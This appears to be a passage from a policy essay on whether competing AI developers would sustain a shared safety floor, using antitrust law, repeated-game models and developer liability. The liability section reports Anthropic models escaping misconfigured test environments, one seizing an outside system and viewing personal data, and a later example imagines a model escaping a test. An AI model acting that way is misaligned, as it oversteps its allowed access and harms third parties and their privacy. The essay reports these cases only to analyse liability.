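Companies that want a floor without a new law would have to agree on one among themselves, which could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman thinks a genuine agreement on safety practices and outside audits would plausibly pass this test.

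An agreement on research shares carries more antitrust risk, because the compute has to be taken from other uses. If it comes from serving customers, they get less service or pay more for it, and a court may see an agreement to limit output. If it comes from capability research, the companies have in effect agreed to improve their products more slowly. The risk grows with the size of the share. The AI Futures Project's division of compute, which leaves 5 percent for building stronger models, would be very hard to defend as a private agreement, though Congress could impose it.

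Showing that less competition would be safer might not help the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is valuable and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress.

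Several people have suggested ways around the problem. Friedman would write an explicit antitrust exemption into the law that made developers liable for each other's catastrophes. Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could then set safety practices for all of them with the government's approval, which he thinks would protect them from antitrust claims over those practices.

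The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated talks between developers, or at least enabled them. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel."

Even a small legal risk could deter a skeptic, whose gains from a floor may be modest. In the earlier example, the rule on copying model weights saved the skeptic a net $3 million a year. If signing an agreement brought a 1 percent chance each year of a $500 million judgment, the expected cost would be $5 million a year, and the skeptic would do better to adopt the rule on its own. That would be lawful, but it wouldn't oblige rivals to do the same.

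### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about the size of the benefits. Suppose again that there are four developers, and that a piece of safety work costs each of them 10 and brings a shared benefit of 1 to every developer, including the one that does it. If each developer's additional private benefit from its own work is above 9, each will do the work alone, and Sacks is right that they need no common floor. If it is between 6 and 9, they gain only by acting together, which is the problem Askell and colleagues describe. If it is below 6, the work isn't worth its cost to the developers even if all four do it. Trout worries that research on rare disasters falls in this last range for a company that gives such disasters no weight.

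The shared benefit matters as much. If it is 3 instead of 1, the developers gain by acting together even with no private benefit, and each will act alone only if its private benefit is above 7. But nobody has good figures for how much one developer gains from another's published research or from the public trust another has earned.

If safety work makes business sense only when every company does it, someone has to check that every company does. Customers can punish only the failures they can see. A government agency would invite accusations of regulatory capture, and a committee of rival companies might break competition law. Outside evaluators might avoid both problems if the companies and their critics could agree on whom to trust, but so far they don't. Amodei has suggested METR for this role, while The Patriot Post quotes Sacks's objection that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors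 and staff."

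## When keeping the floor pays

A developer that would gain this year by dropping the safety floor may still keep it if it expects its rivals to notice and drop theirs too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the January 2026 World Economic Forum. Asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." A safety floor requires much less than a pause, but it is also hard to enforce. If no government enforces it, only the likely reaction of rivals deters a company from dropping it.

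### A small model

Suppose each of *n* developers decides every year whether to keep the floor or drop it. Keeping it costs a developer *C* a year and brings it a private benefit, *B*. If all the developers keep the floor, each also gets a shared benefit, *S*, of which its own effort supplies *S*/*n*. A developer that drops the floor while the others keep it gains a further *R* a year from racing ahead of them. If its lead outlasts the year, *R* includes the later profits. The others find out after a year, and then everyone drops the floor for good.

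The model and its numbers are illustrative, since the real benefits depend on courts, insurers, customers and officials. In millions of dollars, let *C* be 1,000, *B* 380 and *S* 1,200, with five developers. Compared with a world that has no floor, a developer's yearly payoff is

- *B* + *S* − *C*, or 580, if everyone keeps the floor
- *S*(1 − 1/*n*) + *R*, or 960 + *R*, if it alone drops the floor
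- 0 if everyone has dropped it.

A cheat therefore collects 960 + *R* for one year and nothing afterward. An honest developer collects 580 every year. To compare the two we need the discount factor, *d*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the company values next year's profit relative to this year's. A payment of 580 every year, starting now, is worth 580/(1 − *d*) today, which is 5,800 if *d* is 0.9. Keeping the floor pays if

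(*B* + *S* − *C*) / (1 − *d*) ≥ *S*(1 − 1/*n*) + *R*

or, rearranged,

*d* ≥ (*C* − *B* − *S*/*n* + *R*) / (*S*(1 − 1/*n*) + *R*)

The top of the fraction is a developer's net gain from its year of cheating. The developer saves the cost and gets ahead of its rivals, but it gives up its private benefit and its own part of the shared benefit. The bottom is everything it collects that year.

The threshold is 380/960, or about 0.40, if racing ahead brings nothing (*R* is 0). It rises to 0.60 if *R* is 500 and to 0.80 if *R* is 2,000. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a *d* of about 0.91 and would keep the floor in all three cases. A startup with a one in five chance of failing each year gives future gains less weight because it may not survive to receive them. Its *d* is 0.91 × 0.8, or 0.73, so it would cheat if *R* is 2,000.

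A developer that also fears catastrophe benefits more from its rivals' safety work. If this raises *S* from 1,200 to 2,000, the highest threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.62, and even the startup would keep the floor. In this model, anything else that raised *S* by 800 would make the agreement just as easy to keep.

*R* depends on how much a short lead is worth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that each month of lead raises a company's odds of winning the market, against any one rival, by about 8 percent. Among five evenly matched companies, a one-month lead would then raise the cheat's chance of winning from 20 percent to about 21.2 percent. That increase is worth $500 million if the prize is about $41 billion, and $2 billion if the prize is about $163 billion. The 8 percent comes from fitting the model to an assumed race, so these figures show only that a small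 lead can be worth a lot when the prize is very large.

### When an agreement is unnecessary or worthless

If *B* + *S*/*n* is greater than *C* + *R*, the threshold is below zero, and nobody needs an agreement. With no gain from racing, this requires *B* to exceed 760. With *R* at 2,000, *B* must exceed 2,760, nearly three times the cost of the floor. So business reasons that are more than sufficient when racing brings no gain may be far too weak when it does.

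At the other extreme, if *B* + *S* is less than *C*, the threshold is above 1, and no company is patient enough for signing to be worthwhile. In this example, that happens if *B* stays at 380 and *S* falls below 620.

Between these extremes, whether the floor lasts depends on the least convinced company. Suppose *R* is 2,000 and all five companies have a *d* of 0.7. Four fear catastrophe, so their threshold is 0.62 and they would keep the floor. The fifth is a skeptic with a threshold of 0.80, so it cheats, and a year later the other four drop the floor too. Making the four more worried wouldn't help. The fifth company would need a better business reason to keep the floor, or less to gain by racing.

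The agreement doesn't get steadily stronger as *B* rises, because the threat to punish cheating has to be believable. Suppose *B* is 800 and *R* is 500. The formula gives a low threshold of 0.32. But each developer gets 1,040 from its own safety work, which costs it 1,000, so it would keep the floor even if all the others dropped theirs. A rival that knows this can cheat, expecting the others to keep the floor anyway, and collect 1,460 every year instead of 1,000.

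Such companies need some other way to punish a cheat. They could write a penalty into the agreement, which in this example would have to exceed $460 million a year. They could also shut the cheat out of shared testing tools or tell its customers about the cheating. A company that keeps its safeguards out of conviction has the same problem. Anthropic's list of what it will do regardless of its rivals may reassure the public, but Anthropic could not credibly threaten to abandon those measures if a rival cheated.

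### Trust and the other four factors

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the model, shown here in millions of dollars a year with *R* set to 500.

| Factor | What it means | In the model | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all keep the floor | *B* + *S* − *C* | 580 |
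| Low exposure | A company loses little if it keeps the floor alone | *B* + *S*/*n* − *C* | −380 |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by dropping the floor alone | *S*(1 − 1/*n*) + *R* | 1,460 |
| Shared downside | Everyone does badly if all drop the floor | Starting point for the other amounts | 0 |

The fifth factor is high trust that the others will keep the floor. The compliance condition leaves this out because it assumes that everyone starts by complying. To include it, suppose a developer thinks that either all four rivals will keep the floor or none will. If they all do, and *d* is 0.9, the developer gets 5,800 from keeping the floor and 1,460 from cheating, a difference of 4,340. If none do, a developer that keeps the floor loses 380 in the first year and then abandons it. Keeping the floor is therefore better if the developer thinks the chance that its rivals will comply is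 above 380/4,720, or about 8 percent.

A less patient company needs much more trust. If *d* is 0.7, the chance has to be above 45 percent. If *d* is 0.6, which is just under the threshold, no amount of trust is enough.

Customers who favor safe products raise the payoff from keeping the floor, as they did in the earlier two-company game. Fines and damages instead lower the payoff from dropping it, as Askell and colleagues point out. In the model, a reward and a penalty of the same size give a skeptic the same incentive to keep the floor. Suppose a regulator fined every developer below the floor $100 million a year. With *R* at 500, the threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.53, just as it would if customers paid each developer that kept the floor $100 million more. The effect of a fine, however, depends on how well the regulator can detect violations.

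Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone expects everyone else to drop the floor, each does best to drop it too, because being the only one to keep it costs 380. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds the same thing in its two-firm model. When the danger is moderate, mutual racing and mutual restraint can each be stable, and both firms would prefer restraint. But neither firm can bring about mutual restraint just by going first. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start.

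Something therefore has to persuade the companies to start together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm worries that its rival may be the type that never stops. If that worry is strong, both firms race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other moderately, they may either race to disaster or stop in time. Faster news about rivals can then do harm, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Companies starting a safety floor might wait for each other in the same way. A common start date helps, and the signers of the White House accord now have one in their shared deadline for hiring auditors.

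### Races with only one round

Some of the best-known models of an AI race have gloomier results, largely because their companies compete only once. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, or how much each minds losing to another.

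Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if it was going to win anyway, which happens one time in *n*, it has made a disaster slightly more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, both teams choose full safety. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If the five mind losing only half as much, the risk drops to 20 percent. A promise OpenAI made in 2018 would work in this direction. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) first, OpenAI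 would stop competing with it and help.

This model has no *B* and no later rounds in which to punish anyone. Only the disaster a team might cause stops it from cutting precautions, so a team that didn't believe in the disaster would take none. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams, and they mention agreements that would move the teams away from this outcome, but their model doesn't explain why anyone would honor such an agreement.

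Fear of disaster may not do much to discourage racing either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), companies race to be first to artificial general intelligence, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them whoever caused it. Because the loss is the same whether a company comes first or second, it doesn't affect the decision to race. Fear matters more in a repeated game. The worried developer in the earlier example has an *S* of 2,000, of which 400 comes from its own effort and 1,600 from its rivals' safety work. If it abandons the floor, it loses the 400 and, once its rivals retaliate, the 1,600 as well.

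The models also differ on how much the number of companies matters. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make things worse. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two companies put 11 percent of their compute into making models stronger, three put in 50 percent, and four put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. In the floor model, with *R* at 500 and *S* unchanged, the threshold is 0.47 for two developers, 0.60 for five and 0.63 for ten. After the first few developers, adding more barely changes anyone's incentive to comply, although each new one might turn out to be the least convinced of the risk.

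*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also gives a reason to doubt the floor model's assumption that each developer supplies an equal part of the shared benefit. When one of the paper's three companies almost stops capability research, the others slow down only partly, and the risk of catastrophe falls 27 percent as much as it would if all three did the same. An equal share would be 33 percent. That result is about research speed and comes from a scenario that assumes a high risk. But if safety work has the same pattern, a developer acting alone contributes less than *S*/*n* and is more tempted to cheat than the formula suggests.

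### How long a cheat goes unnoticed

If the others take *k* years to discover the cheating, the cheater collects 960 + *R* in each of those years. *d* to the power *k* must then reach the old threshold. This table shows how patient a developer has to be.

| Gain from racing ahead (*R*) | Found after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
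| 500 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2,000, with fear of catastrophe | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Cutting the detection delay from a year to six months lowers the threshold about as much as fear of catastrophe does. With *R* at 2,000, a skeptic needs a *d* of 0.65 if rivals would catch it in six months, while a worried developer needs 0.62 if they would catch it in a year. Hiring faster auditors is probably an easier way to get skeptics into the agreement than convincing their chief executives that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

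*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar result for firms whose only reason to slow down is the danger. It supposes that each firm can hide a new model until release. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain restraint however short the delay before release, and if it is high, they can sustain it however long the delay. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is below some limit. Quick detection therefore can't stop a skeptical firm in that model from cheating, but it can still deter a skeptical firm that has business reasons for restraint.

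Rivals could notice some breaches almost at once. If the floor requires a published test report with each new model, anyone can see when a report is missing. It is much harder to catch a company that counts ordinary product research toward the share of compute it owes to safety, and for that kind of cheating *k* might be many years. This is a reason to prefer a floor that requires visible practices, even if a compute share would do more good if companies honestly kept to it.

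The White House accord doesn't yet settle how quickly anyone would notice a problem. According to Stan, the signers have set no deadline for the audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. The lack of a publication requirement may matter more, because *k* is the time until rivals know, and an auditor might find a problem within weeks but report it only to the company's own board.

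Detection also depends partly on luck. *To regulate or not* (2019) models several teams racing over many rounds. In each round, people may discover that a team is unsafe and refuse to use its products, so that it earns nothing. Customers therefore punish the cheat before its rivals do. Suppose a developer stands to gain 2,000 by racing ahead but has a 30 percent chance of exposure within the year, which would cost it 5,000 in lost business. Its expected gain drops to 500, which lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60.

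More openness can also increase risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take more risks when they know how skilled everyone is, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. With five teams, *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 60 percent to about 67 percent. But a safety floor requires companies to know only whether their rivals are complying, so an auditor could report that a company passed or failed without revealing how good its next model is.

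An auditor checking an agreement about speed would have to reveal more, because the companies need to check how far each of their rivals has got. How much a company could do by cheating before the others react then depends on how far apart they are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies restraint between two countries and assumes, in its main example, that a leader breaking the agreement has to make at least 15.5 months of full-speed progress before the follower is out of contention. Companies a few weeks apart would have far less time to respond.

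### New entrants and unequal companies

Unlike the real industry, the model has a fixed set of identical developers. Suppose a newcomer stays out of the agreement and uses what it saves on safety to take $300 million of business a year from each developer that keeps the floor. Honest developers then earn $280 million a year instead of $580 million. With *R* at 500, the threshold rises from 0.60 to 0.81. If the newcomer takes more than $580 million a year from each honest developer, those developers would do better with no floor. A floor therefore needs a way to bring in successful newcomers before they grow that large, such as having customers who buy only from members.

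Members also differ in how much they gain by racing. A company that trails the others may gain far more than the leader, because it has customers to win back and less reputation to lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a simple version of this in a two-player race. In each round, a player could make a safe move, which cost 1 and took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which was free and took them one and a half steps. Each round had a prize of 4, and the race had a final prize of 100. Falling behind drove players to the unsafe move. The stakes were nothing like a real company's, but the result fits the worry that the weakest member will be the first to cheat.

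Members that gain a lot from the agreement could pay one that gains little. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation becomes more likely if the parties can divide the gains by bargaining. Suppose that *R* is 500 and one of the five developers gives its models away, so it has few paying customers and a private benefit of zero. Its threshold is 0.86, but this falls to 0.73 if each of the other four gives it $50 million a year for as long as it keeps the floor. Their own thresholds rise only from 0.60 to 0.64. Cash payments between competitors would probably alarm antitrust lawyers, but the four could provide free testing tools or shared research instead.

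In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can sustain restraint under a rule that lets the trailing firm develop at full speed until it catches up, while the leader decides when to wait. A safety floor could similarly set lower requirements for a company that is behind, but this would mean less safety work and would strongly tempt every company to claim to be behind.

### Effort that is hard to measure

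Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may fall short without meaning to, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word. If the agreement is vague, rivals have no clear violation to respond to. A company that spends 23 percent of its compute on safety when the floor is 25 percent has broken the agreement, but its four rivals are unlikely to abandon the agreement over that shortfall, and the company, knowing this, may try 21 percent next year.

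False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose each of five honest developers has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly appearing to cheat. An agreement that ends at the first accusation then has only about a 77 percent chance of lasting another year. This lowers a developer's effective *d* from 0.9 to about 0.70, which is still high enough to justify keeping the floor when *R* is 500, but not when *R* is 2,000.

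A milder punishment is one solution. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness, so that one error doesn't start a spiral of distrust. In the model, with *R* at 500, a cheat gains 880 in its first year and then loses 580 for each year that the floor is gone. If *d* is 0.9, two years without the floor are enough to make cheating a loss, and the companies can then restore it. With *R* at 2,000, it takes six years. Companies in a fierce race must therefore go longer without the floor to deter cheating, even though false alarms would do them more harm.

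### A race that might end

Keeping the floor pays only if cheating can be punished later. If everyone knew that the race would end in, say, 2030, no one could punish a company for cheating in the last year, so all of them would drop the floor then. Companies would then have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the present.

An uncertain end is less destructive than a known one. If the race has some chance of ending each year, a developer multiplies its discount factor by the chance that the race continues, as the startup did with its chance of survival. In the experiment on falling behind, each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.8.

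Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing and nobody finally wins. They consider the case for a definite finish line speculative, but warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game with one round. Progress has sped up a great deal since they wrote. If the floor had to last only for the 18 months that Gan's baseline company needs to build AI that outperforms top human experts, an honest developer would earn 870 in that time. With *R* at 500, a cheat caught after a year would already have made 1,460. Rivals would have to catch it within about seven months to keep cheating from paying more than honesty, and even then everyone would be tempted to cheat near the end.

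This gives skeptics an unexpected advantage as partners. Consider a developer that fears catastrophe and also thinks there is a 35 percent chance each year that someone will win the race outright. Its *R* is 2,000 because it sees a huge prize, and its *S* is 2,000 because it fears catastrophe, so its threshold is 0.62. Allowing for the chance that the race ends lowers its *d* from 0.9 to about 0.59, which is below the threshold, so it cheats. A skeptic that expects AI to be an ordinary competitive business for decades sees no final prize. Its *R* is 500, its threshold is 0.60 and its *d* stays at 0.9, so it keeps the floor.

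## How much liability AI developers face

In the model of when keeping the floor is worthwhile, liability is part of *B*, the private benefit. To estimate how much it contributes, we need to know what makes a developer liable, what claims have cost so far, and how much harm never leads to a payment.

### How a developer comes to owe damages

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Suppose a developer tests a hacking model on a network that is meant to be closed. There is a 1 percent chance that someone has left it connected to the internet, in which case the model would do $5 million of damage to strangers' computers. A $10,000 check that removes the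 risk would prevent an expected $50,000 of harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent under this test.

Anthropic had an accident much like this one. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models left their test environments and reached real computer systems, because an error in a cybersecurity test left the environment online. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One early model found a stored password, took control of an outside organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. This was a third-party accident, but the harm Anthropic describes is small, and any damages probably would be too.

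Safety work makes such accidents rarer. If one happens anyway, records of that work help show that the developer took care. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, note that companies can already use their compliance with best practices as evidence of this. But if a developer's tests show that a chatbot encourages self-harm and the developer releases it unchanged, the records become strong evidence for a plaintiff. A skeptical developer might decide that not testing is safer, although courts also hold companies responsible for dangers they should have found.

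Product liability depends on whether the product was defective. A plaintiff might argue that a safer design was feasible or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. Depending on the state and the type of defect, a developer can lose even if it was careful, so records of care help less here, and safety work reduces liability mainly by preventing the harm.

American courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product or a service, and Anthropic tells investors that the answer could affect how much it owes, according to Almazora. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a 14-year-old's suicide to proceed against the companion chatbot maker Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has ruled on the judge's decision.

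A developer can also owe money because it promised to pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit. Anthropic's commercial terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, cover business customers against intellectual property claims over their authorized use of its models, including claims about training data. In return, customers cover Anthropic against claims arising from their own inputs or from use that breaks the terms.

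Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that indemnities encourage care, but an indemnity can do this only for the failures it covers. A copyright indemnity gives Anthropic no extra reason to stop its models from inventing refund policies. Where no indemnity applies, the developer's customer may have to pay. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

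### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Each member state has to pass laws applying it to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data without proving that anyone was careless. A developer also remains responsible for defects it introduces in later updates.

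The directive makes such cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link unless the developer rebuts it, which is easier with thorough test records.

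However, businesses can't claim under the directive, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss. The retailer whose chatbot invented a refund policy, and the store the chatbot accused of selling counterfeit boots, would have to rely on contracts or national law instead.

In the United States, liability for AI still depends mostly on state law, much of it made by judges. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred developers from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

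Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, offered them immunity from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published technical documentation. SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have shielded developers from claims over the largest disasters, such as those that kill or seriously injure 100 people. It would have covered only developers that published safety reports and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

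Weil and Arnold oppose broad shields of this kind. They argue that if developers can earn immunity by publishing reports and letting outsiders check their models, they have much less reason to take precautions the law doesn't require. This objection is especially serious for rare disasters, because nobody yet knows which precautions the law should require.

### The claims so far

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action by authors. The judge had ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic could have avoided the claim by buying the books, but red-teaming its models would not have helped. According to Sellers, its insurance did not cover the full amount.

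The settlement is large, but Anthropic can afford it. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The settlement equals about 9 percent of that, or 17 days of revenue.

Safety work is more relevant to the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide. Seven families filed such suits in November 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). By December 1, 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They include negligence claims announced in October by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs. It is still unclear whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, as KQED's *Families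 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* explains.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, 2026. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so another state could join with little extra work. The states are using a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta over social media.

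The allegations concern how a model responds to people who are in distress or planning violence, so if they are true, better testing and training could have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. In August, about a year after families began suing, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with tighter limits and parental controls. That timing fits the idea that lawsuits make developers more careful, but bad publicity and pressure from legislators could have had the same effect.

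The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also sent Anthropic a civil investigative demand in October 2026. The demand, which works like a subpoena, covers material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. The FTC is making an inquiry and has not accused the company of wrongdoing or named an amount of money. Safety work could help with the questions about product safety, and perhaps security, but much less with those about how the company handles personal data.

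No court has yet decided how much the families' claims are worth. If OpenAI paid a hypothetical $50 million in each of the 33 coordinated cases, the total would be $1.65 billion, a little more than Anthropic's copyright settlement. If better safeguards costing $300 million would have prevented half of those cases, they would have saved OpenAI $825 million in payouts, so even a developer that doubts catastrophic risk would have a financial reason to pay for them.

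That reasoning supports a modest floor. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its operating costs were about $17.6 billion, or $70 billion a year at the same pace. If it expected $1.5 billion of preventable claims every year, and safety work could prevent them all, avoiding those claims would justify spending at most about 2 percent of its operating costs on that work. Careful testing of how chatbots treat teenagers could fit within that budget, but a rule that reserved a quarter of all compute for safety would almost certainly cost far more.

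### Harm that nobody pays for

AI developers may never have to pay for much of the harm that AI does. A plaintiff has to prove causation, which can be hard even when the conversation was saved. Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT helped her cut her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). They have to show that stopping the drug contributed to her death, and no court has tested that claim. In the suicide cases, OpenAI can point to other causes in the person's life.

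Weil and Arnold expect that courts will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems. They contrast this with climate change, where nobody can trace a given flood to one company's emissions. They are probably right about a chatbot whose conversations are saved. Tracing is harder when a fraudster runs a downloaded model on a private computer, or uses several models and leaves no record.

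Harm can also be spread too thinly for anyone to sue. If a million people each lose $20 to scams that a model helped to write, the losses total $20 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer. Class actions help only if the victims can show that the same model harmed them all in much the same way.

These gaps make safety work less valuable to developers. Suppose a developer's models cause $500 million of harm a year, but victims can prove only a fifth of it, so the developer expects to pay $100 million. A $150 million precaution that prevented all the harm would save society $350 million, but the developer would lose $50 million by taking it.

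### When the damages exceed the company

Even a plaintiff with perfect proof can't collect more than the company has. For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. That would just cover the damage from Katrina, but less than 1 percent of the cost of the pandemic.

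Anthropic is in better financial health than its reported loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 suggests. According to Mowshowitz, most of the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose, and its cash flow was positive. But Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of compute, according to Rijo, so after a disaster its suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever money it had left.

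A judgment-proof company has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could pay at most $100 billion, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, because a court can take no more than the developer has. A safety measure that halves the risk would cost $200 million a year, spare the public $500 million of expected harm, and save the developer $50 million in expected liability. The developer therefore turns the measure down, even though it accepts the risk estimate.

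Under Friedman's scheme, the developer's rivals would cover the rest. Suppose there are five identical developers, each with $100 billion and the same risk. An accident at any one of them would now cost all five everything they have. This table shows how much each developer would gain or lose, in millions of dollars a year, compared with what would happen if none of them took the measure.

| Situation | Cost of the measure | Expected damages saved | Net gain |
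|---|---|---|---|
| Liability not shared, all five take the measure | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Liability shared, only this developer takes it | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Liability shared, all five take it | 200 | 250 | 50 |
| Liability shared, only the other four take it | 0 | 200 | 200 |

So sharing liability turns a measure that nobody wants into one that all five developers want everyone to take, though it doesn't make any developer more careful on its own. A common floor is useful in this situation. In the earlier repeated game, with nothing to gain from racing, each developer would keep such an agreement if its discount factor was at least 0.75.

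The example assumes that all five developers accept the 1 in 1,000 estimate. A skeptical developer that put the risk at 1 in 100,000 would expect the agreement to save it only $2.5 million a year. Because the agreement costs it $200 million, it would refuse to sign.

The most obvious objection to Friedman's scheme is moral hazard, since a developer might take less care if its rivals will share the bill. His main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets. Bankrupting the company could backfire, though, if it was close to a safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous buyer picked up its staff and technology. He therefore also considers having rivals start paying once damages reach a fixed sum, and treating their money as a loan that the company must repay. He adds that moral hazard already exists today, because companies that can't pay the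 full damages leave the public to bear the rest. If rivals bore that cost instead, they would have every reason to object to reckless behavior.

Friedman suggests dividing the scheme's costs among companies by their estimated riskiness, based on things like their compute, model size and AI revenue. The US agency that insures bank deposits similarly charges banks by formula. But those figures measure a developer's size, so a large, careful company would pay more than a small, reckless one unless the formula also included audits or test results.

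### Making small accidents expensive

Some disasters are uninsurable because they would be too large for anyone to pay for or would leave no working courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for the risk of such disasters in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse.

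Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident first, in which the model escapes from a test and does $50 million of damage. If courts would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the minor accident, the developer expects to pay $1 billion for the flaw and has a reason to fix it. A company with $131 billion could pay the $10 billion award, but it couldn't pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

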